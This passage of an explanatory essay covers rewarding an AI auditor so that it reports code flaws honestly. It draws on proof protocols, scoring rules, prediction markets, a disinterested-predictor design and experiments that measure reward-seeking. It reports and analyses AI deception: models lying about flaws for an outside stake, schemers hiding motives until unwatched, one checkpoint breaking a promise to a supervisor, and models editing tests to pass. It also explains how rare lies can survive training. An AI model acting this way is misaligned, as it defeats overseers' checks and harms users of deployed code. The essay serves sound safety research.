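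Averaging keeps the budget fixed but weakens the protection, and this tradeoff extends beyond the averaging rule. Chen and colleagues prove that one-message protocols with a gap of about 1/γ, and a verifier limited to logarithmic memory and randomness, can decide exactly the problems that an efficient computation can solve using about γ such questions, all chosen in advance. Using more questions lets the verifier solve harder problems but makes the gap smaller.

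When several provers work as a team, Chen and colleagues define the gap, Δ, as the loss in the team's total expected payment if its answer is wrong. An earlier definition required a significant loss for any departure from the prescribed strategy, but they report that this was too strict even for the protocol it was introduced with. Under their definition, provers may send some incorrect messages with little loss of payment, as long as the final answer is right. The team may divide the payment in any proportions fixed in advance, which matters if only one member has an outside interest. A prover entitled to a tenth of the total bears only a tenth of the loss, so an outside interest worth just over Δ/10 may be enough to tempt it.

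If each prover acts for itself, a loss to the group may not deter any of them. The 2017 definition therefore requires that, whenever the final answer is wrong, some prover who departed from the intended strategy has lost more than 1/α of its own payment, where α is again the inverse of the gap. The loss must occur at a stage of the game that the provers reached.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this model with the question of whether a network's points can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. The first prover gets $1 for saying no. If it says yes, it must supply a colouring, which the verifier is too weak to read in full. The second prover can either approve the colouring for $1 or object that a particular link joins two points of the same colour, which the verifier then checks. If the objection is right, the second prover gets $2 and the first gets nothing. The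 first prover gets $2 if the second approves the colouring or objects wrongly.

The intended outcome is honest, but an outside interest worth just over $1 can change that. Suppose no valid colouring exists and the second prover gains more than $1 if the verifier believes "yes". It will approve a bad colouring. If the first prover expects this, it will submit one even with no outside interest of its own, because it earns $2 for a false "yes" and only $1 for an honest "no". A false "no" is easier to get because the verifier never consults the second prover about it. The first prover only has to value that verdict at more than the $1 it gives up.

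### What a larger budget buys

Multiplying every payment by ten multiplies Δ by ten, so if the prover's outside interest is a fixed sum of money, such as a bribe, the protocol can withstand one ten times as large. Chen and colleagues hold the budget fixed when comparing protocols because a large enough budget can make a tiny gap look large. A fair comparison uses Δ/*c*, the gap as a share of the largest payment.

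Based on that share, the table below shows how large the maximum payment must be to cover an outside interest of one dollar. The circuit check in the table follows a random path through ten layers and pays nothing if it finds an error.

| Protocol | Gap as a share of the largest payment | Largest payment needed to cover a $1 interest |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count by the Brier rule, 20 variables | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | $1.1 trillion |
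| Yes or no, matched against one random test, 20 variables | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | $524,000 |
| Circuit check, ten layers | 1/1,024 | $1,024 |
| Proof required for "yes", half payment for "no" | 1/6 | $6 |

Under the Brier rule, an honest Merlin earns at least three quarters of the maximum payment on average, so Arthur would pay him more than $800 billion to guard against a one-dollar bribe.

Campanelli and Datta define the loss as a fraction of the honest prover's reward, so this fraction stays the same if the designer multiplies all payments by the same factor. This makes protocols easier to compare, but a designer has to convert the fraction back into an amount before comparing it with *B*.

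A designer can also raise the gap by repeating the check. Campanelli and colleagues point out that if one check catches a lie with probability 1/*T*, then *r* repetitions catch it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*T*)^*r*. For the ten-layer circuit, a gap of half the payment takes 710 repetitions of ten steps each, or 7,100 steps. The whole circuit has at most 1,023 operations, so the verifier would do less work by recomputing it.

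Multiplying the reward is less dependable if the prover is a model in training. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group's average by the group's standard deviation, so making every reward ten times as large leaves the model's updates unchanged. Without that division, larger rewards mainly produce larger training steps, and Adam, a widely used optimizer, cancels most of that effect.

Even if a training algorithm did respond to the larger reward, it might not change how the model weighs reward against other things. A fee ten times as large does more to offset a bribe because a cloud company can spend the money, whereas a model has nothing to spend its score on. If a model is motivated both to score well and to get the program deployed, training as a whole has shaped the balance between those motives, and a developer has no particular reason to expect that balance to shift in proportion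 to the numbers in the reward function.

Rescaling does work if the competing interest is another part of the training reward. Suppose a developer rewards accurate audits and adds a bonus for user satisfaction, and users are happier to hear "no flaw". The extra satisfaction is then *B*, and the developer can measure it. Tripling only the accuracy reward triples Δ relative to *B*. GRPO preserves that change because it divides the total reward by a single number, which keeps its parts in proportion.

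### Laziness and motive

Theorists introduced the utility gap for provers that don't bother to get the answer right. In 2018, Chen and colleagues observed that an honest prover may earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one, and that real service providers may not care about such a small difference. They also wanted the payment to cover the provider's computing costs. In 2015, Chen and colleagues worried about a prover that would "get lazy" and return a default answer without computing anything. Their 2017 paper calls provers that ignore small losses "insensitive".

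For these provers, the gap has to exceed the extra effort honesty takes. Campanelli and colleagues state this condition for a prover that must search for a witness. Its reward for honesty, minus the effort of searching and running the protocol, has to exceed what it would earn by running the protocol without a witness, minus the effort of doing so.

The same calculation shows that a good gap may not prevent laziness in the code audit. Under the protocol that pays 1/2 for "no", an AI that says "no flaw" without looking always earns 1/2. Suppose a fraction *f* of programs have a flaw and a search that costs *k* always finds it. An AI that searches earns 1/2 + *f*/2 − *k* on average, so searching is worthwhile only if *k* is below *f*/2. If one program in fifty has a flaw, the search has to cost less than 0.01 units. The gap of 1/6 doesn't capture this because it measures the loss on each input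 separately, while a prover that hasn't searched doesn't know whether its program has a flaw.

The formulas treat laziness and an outside interest the same way, since in both cases the prover lies if it gains more than the reward it loses by lying. But laziness can save a prover no more than the effort of doing the work, which the engineers can estimate from the computing time and set the payments to cover. With an outside interest, the prover's gain depends on what people do once they believe the false conclusion, and the protocol doesn't limit that. For example, auditing a small game's login code may take as much computation as auditing a bank's, but a hidden way into the bank is worth far more.

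Lazy provers and provers with a motive also make different mistakes. A lazy prover gives its default answer whenever the work takes too much computation, whether or not the error matters to anyone. A prover with a motive can do all the work, find the flaw, and lie only about the programs it wants to exploit. It may lie even if it cares about every fraction of a cent, because it gains more from the conclusion than it loses in reward. So a protocol that is robust against provers that ignore losses below 1/*u* is robust against a motive only if that motive is also worth less than 1/*u*. Knowing the amount of computation required doesn't help engineers determine whether it is.

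## Changing the payments or removing the interest

If the engineers know what the AI stands to gain from a verdict, they can subtract that gain from its reward. Boutilier worked out how to do this in his example of a weather forecaster who may get a small kickback if the mayor rents the banquet hall.

### Charging for the benefit

Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%. The mayor pays the forecaster by the Brier rule, with a maximum of 2, and she gets a kickback worth 0.3 units if the mayor rents the hall. If she believes the chance of rain is 40%, saying 50% lowers her expected Brier payment by only 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 and earns her the kickback, so she says 50%. Boutilier's remedy is to keep the Brier payment but deduct 0.3 whenever the mayor rents the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, leaving her with only the Brier payment, which is highest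 on average when she is honest.

Boutilier proved that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert equals a proper scoring rule minus the expert's benefit from the decision taken. Under any payment rule, the expert maximizes the sum of the payment and her benefit. If honesty maximizes that sum for every belief she might hold, the sum is by definition a proper scoring rule, so the payment is that scoring rule minus her benefit. A mayor who ignores the kickback therefore can't rule out misreporting in general.

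The mayor doesn't have to reveal the threshold in advance. She only needs to announce the scoring rule and promise to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the decision that follows, as long as she can verify that decision afterwards.

Arthur can do the same in the counting protocol. If Merlin gains *B* when Arthur records "yes", Arthur deducts his estimate *D* of that gain whenever he records "yes". Merlin then behaves as if his outside interest were *B* − *D*, so the reward gap has to exceed only the error in Arthur's estimate. With 20 variables, Arthur needed a maximum payment of $1.1 trillion to outweigh a one-dollar bribe, but if he knows the size of the bribe, he can cancel it with a one-dollar deduction. If he has to estimate it and payments are limited to $2, his estimate must be accurate to within about two trillionths of a dollar to keep Merlin honest on every formula.

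### When the estimate is wrong

Boutilier also showed that if the mayor knows each of the expert's benefits to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. Here, "within δ" means that the highest and lowest possible values of a benefit differ by at most δ. The factor of two arises because the mayor may both underestimate the expert's benefit from the decision a lie would lead to and overestimate her benefit from the decision an honest report would lead to. A *uniform* rule estimates every benefit at the same point in its range, such as the midpoint, which limits the two errors, and so the expert's gain, to a total of δ.

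How far an expert misreports depends on the scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, her expected reward for honesty is a convex function of her belief, and the more sharply the function curves, the more expected reward she loses by a given exaggeration. By Boutilier's bound, if *m* is the function's smallest second derivative, her best report lies within √(4δ/*m*) of her true belief, or within √(2δ/*m*) under a uniform rule.

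In the counting protocol, the honest reward is 2 − 2*p*(1 − *p*), so *m* is 4. With δ = 0.02, the uniform bound is 0.1. If Arthur asks whether at least half the assignments satisfy the formula, an error of 0.02 in his estimate can give him a wrong answer whenever the true fraction is within 0.1 of one half. Merlin falsely says "yes" for fractions between 0.4 and 0.5 if Arthur deducts too little, and falsely says "no" for fractions between 0.5 and 0.6 if Arthur deducts too much.

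Arthur can narrow this band by multiplying the Brier reward by 100 without changing the deduction. That raises *m* to 400 and cuts the band to 0.01 on either side of one half. Because the bound is a square root, he has to pay a hundred times as much each time he makes the band ten times narrower.

Arthur can pay less by making the curve bend sharply only where a report can change the decision, as Boutilier recommends. The simpler scheme in which Merlin says only yes or no is an extreme case, because its curve is straight except for a kink at one half. Under that scheme, an error of 0.02 affects only fractions within 0.01 of one half. Arthur gets the same accuracy as with the hundredfold Brier reward, but his largest payment before any deduction is 1 instead of 200.

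Boutilier adds that the remaining lies do the mayor limited harm, because a small exaggeration can tip the decision only near the threshold, where the mayor is almost indifferent between the park and the hall. This is less reassuring in the code audit. A flaw that lets a user in without a password may be just as useful to an attacker if one input triggers it as if a million do. The engineers therefore care a great deal whether a program has one such input or none, but lying about that difference reduces the prover's payment the least.

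### Getting the expert to take part

A large deduction may leave an honest expert owing money. If the kickback is worth 3 units, a forecaster who honestly predicts rain has an expected payment between −1.5 and −1 after the deduction, so she would rather not forecast.

Boutilier therefore considers two further conditions. *Weak participation* requires that an honest expert never expect a negative payment. *Strong participation* requires that she do at least as well by reporting honestly as she would if she stayed silent and the mayor happened to make her favourite decision. In the example, the mayor can satisfy both by adding 1.5 to every payment. An honest forecast of rain then costs the mayor between 0 and 0.5 units, but an honest forecast of dry weather costs between 3 and 3.5, because the mayor in effect has to match the kickback.

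According to Boutilier, paying this much makes sense only if the expert's interest is small compared with what the decision is worth to the decision maker. Otherwise, he suggests finding an expert with similar interests, or one who has to answer, such as an employee. In a market with several self-interested experts, he expects the required subsidy to grow in proportion to their number.

An AI model can't refuse the job, but it can report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. If the engineers deploy programs that the audit leaves undecided, an AI that wants a program deployed gains *B* by giving this answer. If they hold such programs back, it gains nothing by doing so, and they don't have to reward it for reaching a conclusion.

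### If nobody knows the stake

Charging for a benefit works only if the estimate is close to the truth, so uncertainty about the size of Merlin's interest is a bigger problem than the size itself. Suppose Arthur thinks that Merlin either has no interest in the answer or gains 1 unit from "yes". If Arthur deducts nothing and Merlin has the interest, Merlin says "yes" to every formula. If Arthur deducts 1 and Merlin has no interest, Merlin says "no" to every formula, because a false "no" lowers his payment by at most 0.5 under the Brier rule. If Arthur deducts 0.5, he is off by 0.5 in either case, which is enough to make Merlin answer falsely for almost every formula whose true answer is "no" if he has the interest, or "yes" if he doesn't.

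Arthur can't solve this by asking Merlin what he stands to gain. Boutilier mentions preliminary results suggesting that a decision maker who acts on the best available forecast can't, in general, get an expert to report both her forecast and her preferences truthfully. An AI with a hidden stake would also have an incentive to let the engineers underestimate that stake, because it would keep whatever they failed to deduct.

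The method also doesn't work for an unlimited stake, because the deduction has to be about as large as *B*, so the range of payments has to grow with *B*. If the AI is a trained model, the engineers would deduct from its training score, which may do nothing to offset a goal unrelated to that score.

The method suits interests that the developer created and can measure, such as a bonus for user satisfaction in the training reward. If answering "no flaw" earns a larger bonus, the developer can subtract the difference from the audit reward for that answer.

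### Markets in which a trader has a stake

A known stake can sometimes be harmless even if nobody adjusts the payments. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2011) studies prediction markets, in which people bet on an event and the price serves as a forecast. In its example, a public health agency uses a market to forecast flu activity and buys vaccines accordingly. A vaccine manufacturer that trades in the market has a reason to push the forecast up.

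Their model has two traders, Alice and Bob. Alice adjusts the market's probability once, and then Bob adjusts it once. Each has some private evidence, and a logarithmic scoring rule rewards each for improving the forecast. Alice also has an outside stake, a payoff that rises with the final probability.

In the later journal version, Chen, Gao and colleagues give an example in which Alice puts the chance of widespread flu at 0.64 if her evidence is strong and 0.54 if it is weak. Her outside payoff equals the final probability. If Bob believed her reports, Alice would report 0.64 even with weak evidence, because she would lose 0.021 in the market and gain 0.1 outside it. Bob therefore can't trust that a report of 0.64 means her evidence is strong.

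Bob can believe a higher report. With weak evidence, Alice would never report more than about 0.747, because she would lose more in the market than the 0.1 she could gain. With strong evidence, a report of 0.747 is closer to what she believes and loses her only 0.028. So there is an equilibrium in which Alice reports 0.747 if her evidence is strong and 0.54 if it is weak. Bob can then tell which evidence she has, and he corrects the forecast by combining it with his own. When her evidence is strong, Alice accepts a loss in the market so that Bob will believe her, much as job applicants in the economist Michael Spence's well-known model pay for an education to prove their ability.

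This works only if Alice is willing to go at least as high with strong evidence as with weak evidence, which depends on how the two traders' evidence is related. Even then, there are other equilibria in which she makes the same report whatever she knows. A rule with limited penalties can also handle only limited stakes. Under the counting protocol's Brier rule, Alice can lose at most 0.58 by misreporting when her belief is 0.54, so if she stood to gain more than that by misleading Bob, no equilibrium would fully reveal her evidence.

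Bob also has to know what Alice stands to gain. Suppose he knows only the probability that she has an outside stake. Without a stake, Alice would honestly report 0.64 when her evidence is strong, but with a stake and weak evidence, she could make the same report. Chen, Gao and colleagues prove that if the stake is large enough to make this imitation worthwhile, no equilibrium fully separates the two cases, whatever the probability that she has a stake. Engineers who don't know whether an AI has a hidden goal are in Bob's position, and a costly report from the AI can't prove to them that it has none.

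Some evidence suggests that real markets cope better. Chen, Gao and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Robin Hanson and others in which half the traders earned a bonus for high prices. Everyone knew that there were manipulators but not who they were, and prices remained as accurate as before because the other traders counteracted the manipulation. Those other traders had private information about what the asset was worth. Engineers who rely on an AI because they can't analyse the program themselves have much less information they could use to counteract manipulation.

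### Arbiters with bets of their own

Online prediction markets with no central operator may let a group of arbiters vote on what happened. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) addresses arbiters who may have placed bets themselves. It proposes increasing the pay for honest votes until it outweighs their stake in the outcome.

The market has no independent record of the truth to check arbiters' reports against, so it pays each arbiter for agreeing with another chosen at random, a method known as *peer prediction*. The payments for "yes" and "no" are weighted so that an arbiter does best by reporting what they saw, as long as the others do too. Each share pays out, in dollars, the fraction of arbiters who voted "yes". With *m* arbiters, one vote changes the value of a share by 1/*m* dollars, so an arbiter who holds *n* shares can gain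 *n*/*m* dollars by voting falsely.

Let *k* be the scale of the arbiters' pay. Let *d* be the difference that an arbiter's own observation makes to the probability that a colleague saw a "yes". It is close to 1 for a question like who won a basketball final and lower for whether a politician lied in a debate. An honest vote earns *kd*/2 more on average than a false one, so honesty pays if

*k* ≥ 2*n*/(*md*).

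For example, with ten arbiters, one who holds 1,000 shares can gain $100 by voting falsely. If *d* is 0.8, *k* has to be at least $250. If the question is vaguer and *d* is 0.3, *k* has to be at least $667. Adding arbiters gives each of them less influence, but it doesn't reduce the total cost because the market has to pay more of them.

Freeman and colleagues calculate that trading fees could cover the cost. A fee of less than 5% is enough if the question is clear, nobody accounts for more than 2% of the money traded, and each person trades only once. But they have to cap what each arbiter can spend in the market, because an arbiter's stake could otherwise be arbitrarily large. They defend the cap by suggesting that arbiters be chosen after trading closes, so that nobody can place a large bet in a market they know they will judge.

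Engineers could borrow that idea by choosing the auditing model only after the program is finished, which would make it harder for an AI to plant a flaw and then clear it in the audit. But they have no way to cap what a verdict is worth to that model. The guarantee also assumes that the other arbiters are honest. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that arbiters might earn more by all voting in an uninformative way. If the arbiters were copies of one model with the same hidden goal, they could all vote "no flaw" and be paid for agreeing.

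### Weakening the link to the decision

An auditor can also reduce an outside interest by making the prover's answer matter less. Boutilier points out that a mayor who keeps the threshold secret gives the forecaster less reason to misreport, though some reason remains. Suppose she thinks that every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If she reports a chance of rain *q*, she gets the kickback with probability *q*, so she maximizes

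−2(*p* − *q*)² + *Bq*.

Her best report is *p* + *B*/4, up to a maximum of 1. With *B* = 0.02, she exaggerates by 0.005, but she might exaggerate by as much as 0.1 if she knew the threshold. With *B* = 4 or more, she always says that rain is certain.

Secrecy wouldn't help much in the code audit, because any capable AI would guess that "no flaw" makes deployment more likely. The engineers could instead randomize, which Boutilier also suggests to weaken the incentive. If they randomly rejected nine out of ten programs the AI cleared, a "no flaw" verdict would be worth only *B*/10 to the AI. But they would also discard nine out of ten good programs, and an AI with an unlimited stake would still lie.

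Boutilier also suggests limiting which decisions a report can lead to. Engineers might use the AI's verdict to decide whether to release a small game, but never whether to release a bank's login code. The AI then gains nothing by lying about the bank's code, but someone has to audit that code in another way.

### Training a predictor without a stake

The most ambitious proposal is to build an AI for which *B* is zero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), published by the Montreal non-profit LawZero, describes a design for one. The system takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The paper calls it *disinterested* because its training is meant to give it no stake in the effects of its predictions. Earlier proposals for question-answering "oracles" tried to contain an AI that might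 already have goals of its own, while this one tries to prevent the goals from forming.

The predictor is trained to report the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and a set of starting assumptions. Its training loss is lowest when it reports exactly those probabilities, as with a proper scoring rule. Bengio and colleagues add two safeguards against motives that training might introduce.

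Human text could teach a model to imitate people's goals along with their words. To avoid this, the design records most text as the fact that a particular source said something. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat becomes evidence that its author made the claim, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true.

The other safeguard is *consequence-invariant* training, in which nothing in the training process may favour a predictor because of what its deployed predictions cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also rules out choosing between saved versions of the predictor by how accurate each was after release, because that would favour predictors that make the world easier to predict, for instance through self-fulfilling forecasts.

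A separate program, the guardrail, decides whether to release each answer. It asks the predictor how much the release would raise the odds of some specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A dangerous predictor is one that would still cause too much risk of that harm with the guardrail in place. The central theorem bounds the probability that training produces one:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

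All the predictors that random initialization could produce can be sorted into bands with similar training loss. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a million, the bound would be one in a thousand. The proof takes only a few lines, so the safety case depends on the reasons for believing *R* and *C* are small.

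Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users through 100 critical messages each, it would have to misjudge 10,000 messages in the harmful direction. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, a fraction of 10^−20,000 would make them all. They argue that *C* is small because training contains no signal that points towards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

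The 10^−20,000 figure is only an illustration, and Bengio and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors wouldn't be independent if a predictor had a hidden goal, since one goal could produce all 10,000 of them. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a predictor would still be rare at any given level of loss and that training wouldn't reward its goal. That may be right, but nobody has measured it. They say that neither *R* nor *C* can be computed directly in practice, and that a search for dangerous predictors could disprove a claim that *R* is small but couldn't confirm it.

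The argument is also weaker for the code audit than for the chatbot, because it covers harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistaken prediction, and one false "no flaw" may be enough to let an attacker into a bank. If the harm requires only one error, the illustrative 1% is not raised to the power of 10,000, and one predictor in a hundred would make that error.

Consequence-invariance also has limits. Its formal version requires training to treat possible futures symmetrically if they are indistinguishable under the starting assumptions. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the prediction influences which way it goes. A predictor that satisfies the condition can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. It can still steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.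 Bengio and colleagues concede that the requirement is hard to test from a model's behaviour.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the design, argues that an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to do it. The 2026 paper doesn't guarantee the safety of agents built around the predictor. The post also argues that an AI that takes no actions can't learn what causes what, and would fall behind AIs that can explore. One commenter replied that people's writing already contains a lot of causal knowledge. For an audit, the engineers could run the tests themselves and give the predictor the results, though choosing informative tests is a large part of the work.

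Engineers can't yet apply any of this to an existing auditor. Bengio and colleagues specify what the text processing must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it, and their predictor doesn't start from a pre-trained language model. The argument therefore doesn't cover a model that has already gone through ordinary pre-training and reinforcement learning.

If someone did build the predictor as specified, the engineers could judge it by how its developer trained it and wouldn't have to estimate *B*. If a goal emerged anyway, the guardrail could fail because it relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm. A predictor with the goal of getting a flawed program deployed could report that clearing it was safe.

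## Judging what a trained model pursues

An auditing AI trained with ordinary pre-training and reinforcement learning may have an outside interest that nobody chose. The engineers have to estimate *B* from what such training tends to produce and from how the model behaves. Both kinds of evidence are indirect, because models with very different aims can get the same score.

### Motives that earn the same score

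Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes models that pursue reward for its own sake from models that score well in training as a means to power later, which Carlsmith calls *schemers*. Later work builds on this distinction.

*Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay by Alex Mallen for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, adds several motives that Mallen considers about as plausible. Reward leads training to reinforce a behaviour, reinforcement gives that behaviour influence over the deployed model, and this influence lets the model bring about other things. A model could aim at any link in this chain and still score well.

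A model that wants only *reward on the current episode* most closely matches a rational prover. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. If the audit has its own reward, such a model has no stake in the verdict, so *B* is zero. But if a single reward covers both writing the program and auditing it, reporting a flaw may lower the model's score for programming, so the developer has given the model a reason to report "no flaw".

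Some models might care about reward in later episodes too. Suppose the flaw comes from a shortcut that copies of the model use to pass coding tests, and reporting the flaw would lead the developer to block the shortcut. If the copies would then lose 0.1 units of reward in each of 100 later episodes, a model that cares about all those episodes has an outside interest of 10 in "no flaw". That is sixty times the reward gap of 1/6 in the protocol that rewards a proof of "yes".

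An *influence-seeker* wants to keep shaping how the AI behaves, and in particular to be the one doing the work after deployment. It will give up reward if that helps it stay in use. It cares about a verdict only if the verdict makes developers more likely to keep it.

A schemer has a goal that influence would let it achieve, so its interest in a verdict could be any size. At the other extreme, a model may have no stable aim, only a mix of habits and local goals that together score well. Such a model might report flaws in one kind of program and play them down in another, so *B* would not be a single number.

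Redwood Research discusses *honest tests*, which could reveal some of these motives. In these tests, developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about the current episode should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then not deploy it. An influence-seeker would refuse to hide its motives.

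| What the model pursues | Outside interest in a scored audit | Expected response to an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode | None, if the audit has its own reward | Takes the reward |
| Later reward, or influence | The verdict's effect on later reward or on the model's continued use | Refuses, to avoid removal |
| Another goal, with reward as a means | The verdict's effect on that goal, possibly without limit | Refuses, to avoid removal |
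| No stable aim | Varies with the context | Hard to predict |

Accepting the offer is strong evidence of misalignment, but refusing it is weak evidence either way, because both a well-behaved model and a reward-seeker that didn't believe the offer would refuse. Redwood Research warns that training models to refuse may just teach reward-seekers to disbelieve such offers.

Actual models will probably have mixed motives. Redwood Research expects that a slight long-term ambition would barely affect an honest test, where the model has a lot of reward to gain, but could lead to sabotage wherever sabotage forfeits little reward. Lying forfeits little reward in a protocol with a small reward gap.

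### What training removes

There is a good argument that training weakens any interest that costs a model reward. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has a toy model of how a trait spreads during reinforcement learning. Let *p* be the probability that a model reasons about its reward in a given episode. Let *s*₁ be its average reward when it does, and *s*₀ its average reward when it doesn't. Its overall average is then *ps*₁ + (1 − *p*)*s*₀. Simple gradient training changes the log-odds of the trait, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), at a rate proportional to

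*p*(1 − *p*)(*s*₁ − *s*₀).

The trait spreads if it raises the reward and declines if it lowers it.

The same formula applies to lying. If *p* is the probability that an auditing model lies for the sake of an outside interest, and lying lowers its reward by *d* units on average, then the last factor is −*d*. Since *d* is at least the reward gap, a large gap both deters lies and lets training remove them. A tiny gap does neither, as in the counting protocol, where the reward lost to the smallest lie would be too small to distinguish from the randomness of Arthur's draws.

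Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), training pushes about 250 times harder against a lie that the model tells half the time than against one it tells once in a thousand episodes. Rare lies can therefore survive a long training run. Training also acts only on the lies a model tells, not on the interest behind them. If a model would lie only about a bank's login code, and it never audits a bank's code during training, it is never penalized for that interest.

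The same post uses its toy model to support the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader rewards helps in nearly all environments, whereas a trick for passing one kind of test is useless in most others. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant.

This is some reason to expect trained models to track reward, as a rational prover does. But schemers also reason about what the grader wants, and the toy model predicts only how often such reasoning occurs, not what a trained model uses it for.

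The main reply to the selection argument is that a model can earn full reward throughout training and act on its other aims afterwards. If it lies only when it is confident that nobody is training or testing it, then *p* is zero in every training episode, and training has nothing to penalize. To do this, the model must be able to tell when it is being trained or tested, or at least avoid lying when it is unsure.

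Redwood Research's partial answer is that a schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, roughly "seek reward only as long as it serves my goal". The second half never affects behaviour during training, so it might gradually disappear and leave a model that simply pursues reward or influence. This is plausible, but the argument doesn't establish how quickly it would happen. The resulting model could also be an influence-seeker, which hides its motives just as a schemer does.

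Developers also add selection pressure if they keep retraining or discarding models that visibly misbehave. The models that survive may be well behaved or may be better at hiding misbehavior, and Redwood Research considers the second outcome a serious risk. Passing many rounds of inspection therefore isn't by itself strong evidence that *B* is small. The selection argument works well against interests that often lead a model to give up substantial reward, but it offers little protection against an interest that the model acts on only when it expects to get away with it.

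### Teaching two copies opposite facts

Experiments can at least test whether a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader wants. This is hard to see in ordinary use, because a model that follows its developer's intentions and one that follows the grader behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended. To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader and observed how the models' behaviour changed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

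Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models may not believe the statement or may recognize it as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a contrast between what the grader and the users wanted as a test, and wrote the code that users wanted. The team therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, that presented the preferences of various parties as fact. The documents never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so that the model couldn't just imitate what it read.

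Teaching a model one such fact wasn't enough. The team had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then taught it that European law favours a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. A model that learns what its grader likes could similarly infer that users like the same thing. So the team taught each model that the grader and another party wanted opposite things.

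The procedure is:

1. Choose a feature *f* that code either has or lacks, such as building lists with a compact expression called a comprehension instead of a loop.
2. Teach one copy of the model that the grader *G* prefers *f* and another party *D*, such as the developer, prefers its opposite, ¬*f*.
3. Teach a second copy the reverse.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and measure how often each one's code has the feature.

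The *grader gap*, as the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls it, is

grader gap = rate_*f*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers ¬*f*) − rate_*f*(*G* prefers ¬*f*, *D* prefers *f*).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 10%, the gap is 80 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that favours the developer has a negative gap. Højmark and colleagues also compute the gap in log-odds to average over common and rare features, since a rate that starts near 0% cannot fall much and one that starts near 100% cannot rise much.

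They first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, so they knew the right answer for each. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to that version's weak training, noting that the original model already favoured the grader.

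They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party the grader opposed. Gaps for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two.

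Coding style is harmless, so the team repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, even though it couldn't finish its task without it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
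|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, which the team says it picked for effect, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would fail it if the tests didn't pass, and noted that it was about to deceive the supervisor. It then made the promise and broke it. The difference between checkpoints also appeared in a second scenario, in which a model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed.

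The 9% matters as much as the 87% to an auditor who relies on payment. The late checkpoint was mostly honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, as a rational prover should be. The 87% shows what happens when the payment rule rewards the wrong thing.

The last experiment used two models that had learned to cheat by editing tests when Redwood Research trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. For gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points before that training to 86 afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b became more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

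### What the grader gap leaves open

Højmark and colleagues state that their definition of reward-seeking doesn't distinguish a model that values reward itself from one that seeks it as a means to another goal. While a grader is present, both do what they think it rewards. An 86-point gap is therefore compatible with any level of outside interest, from zero to very large.

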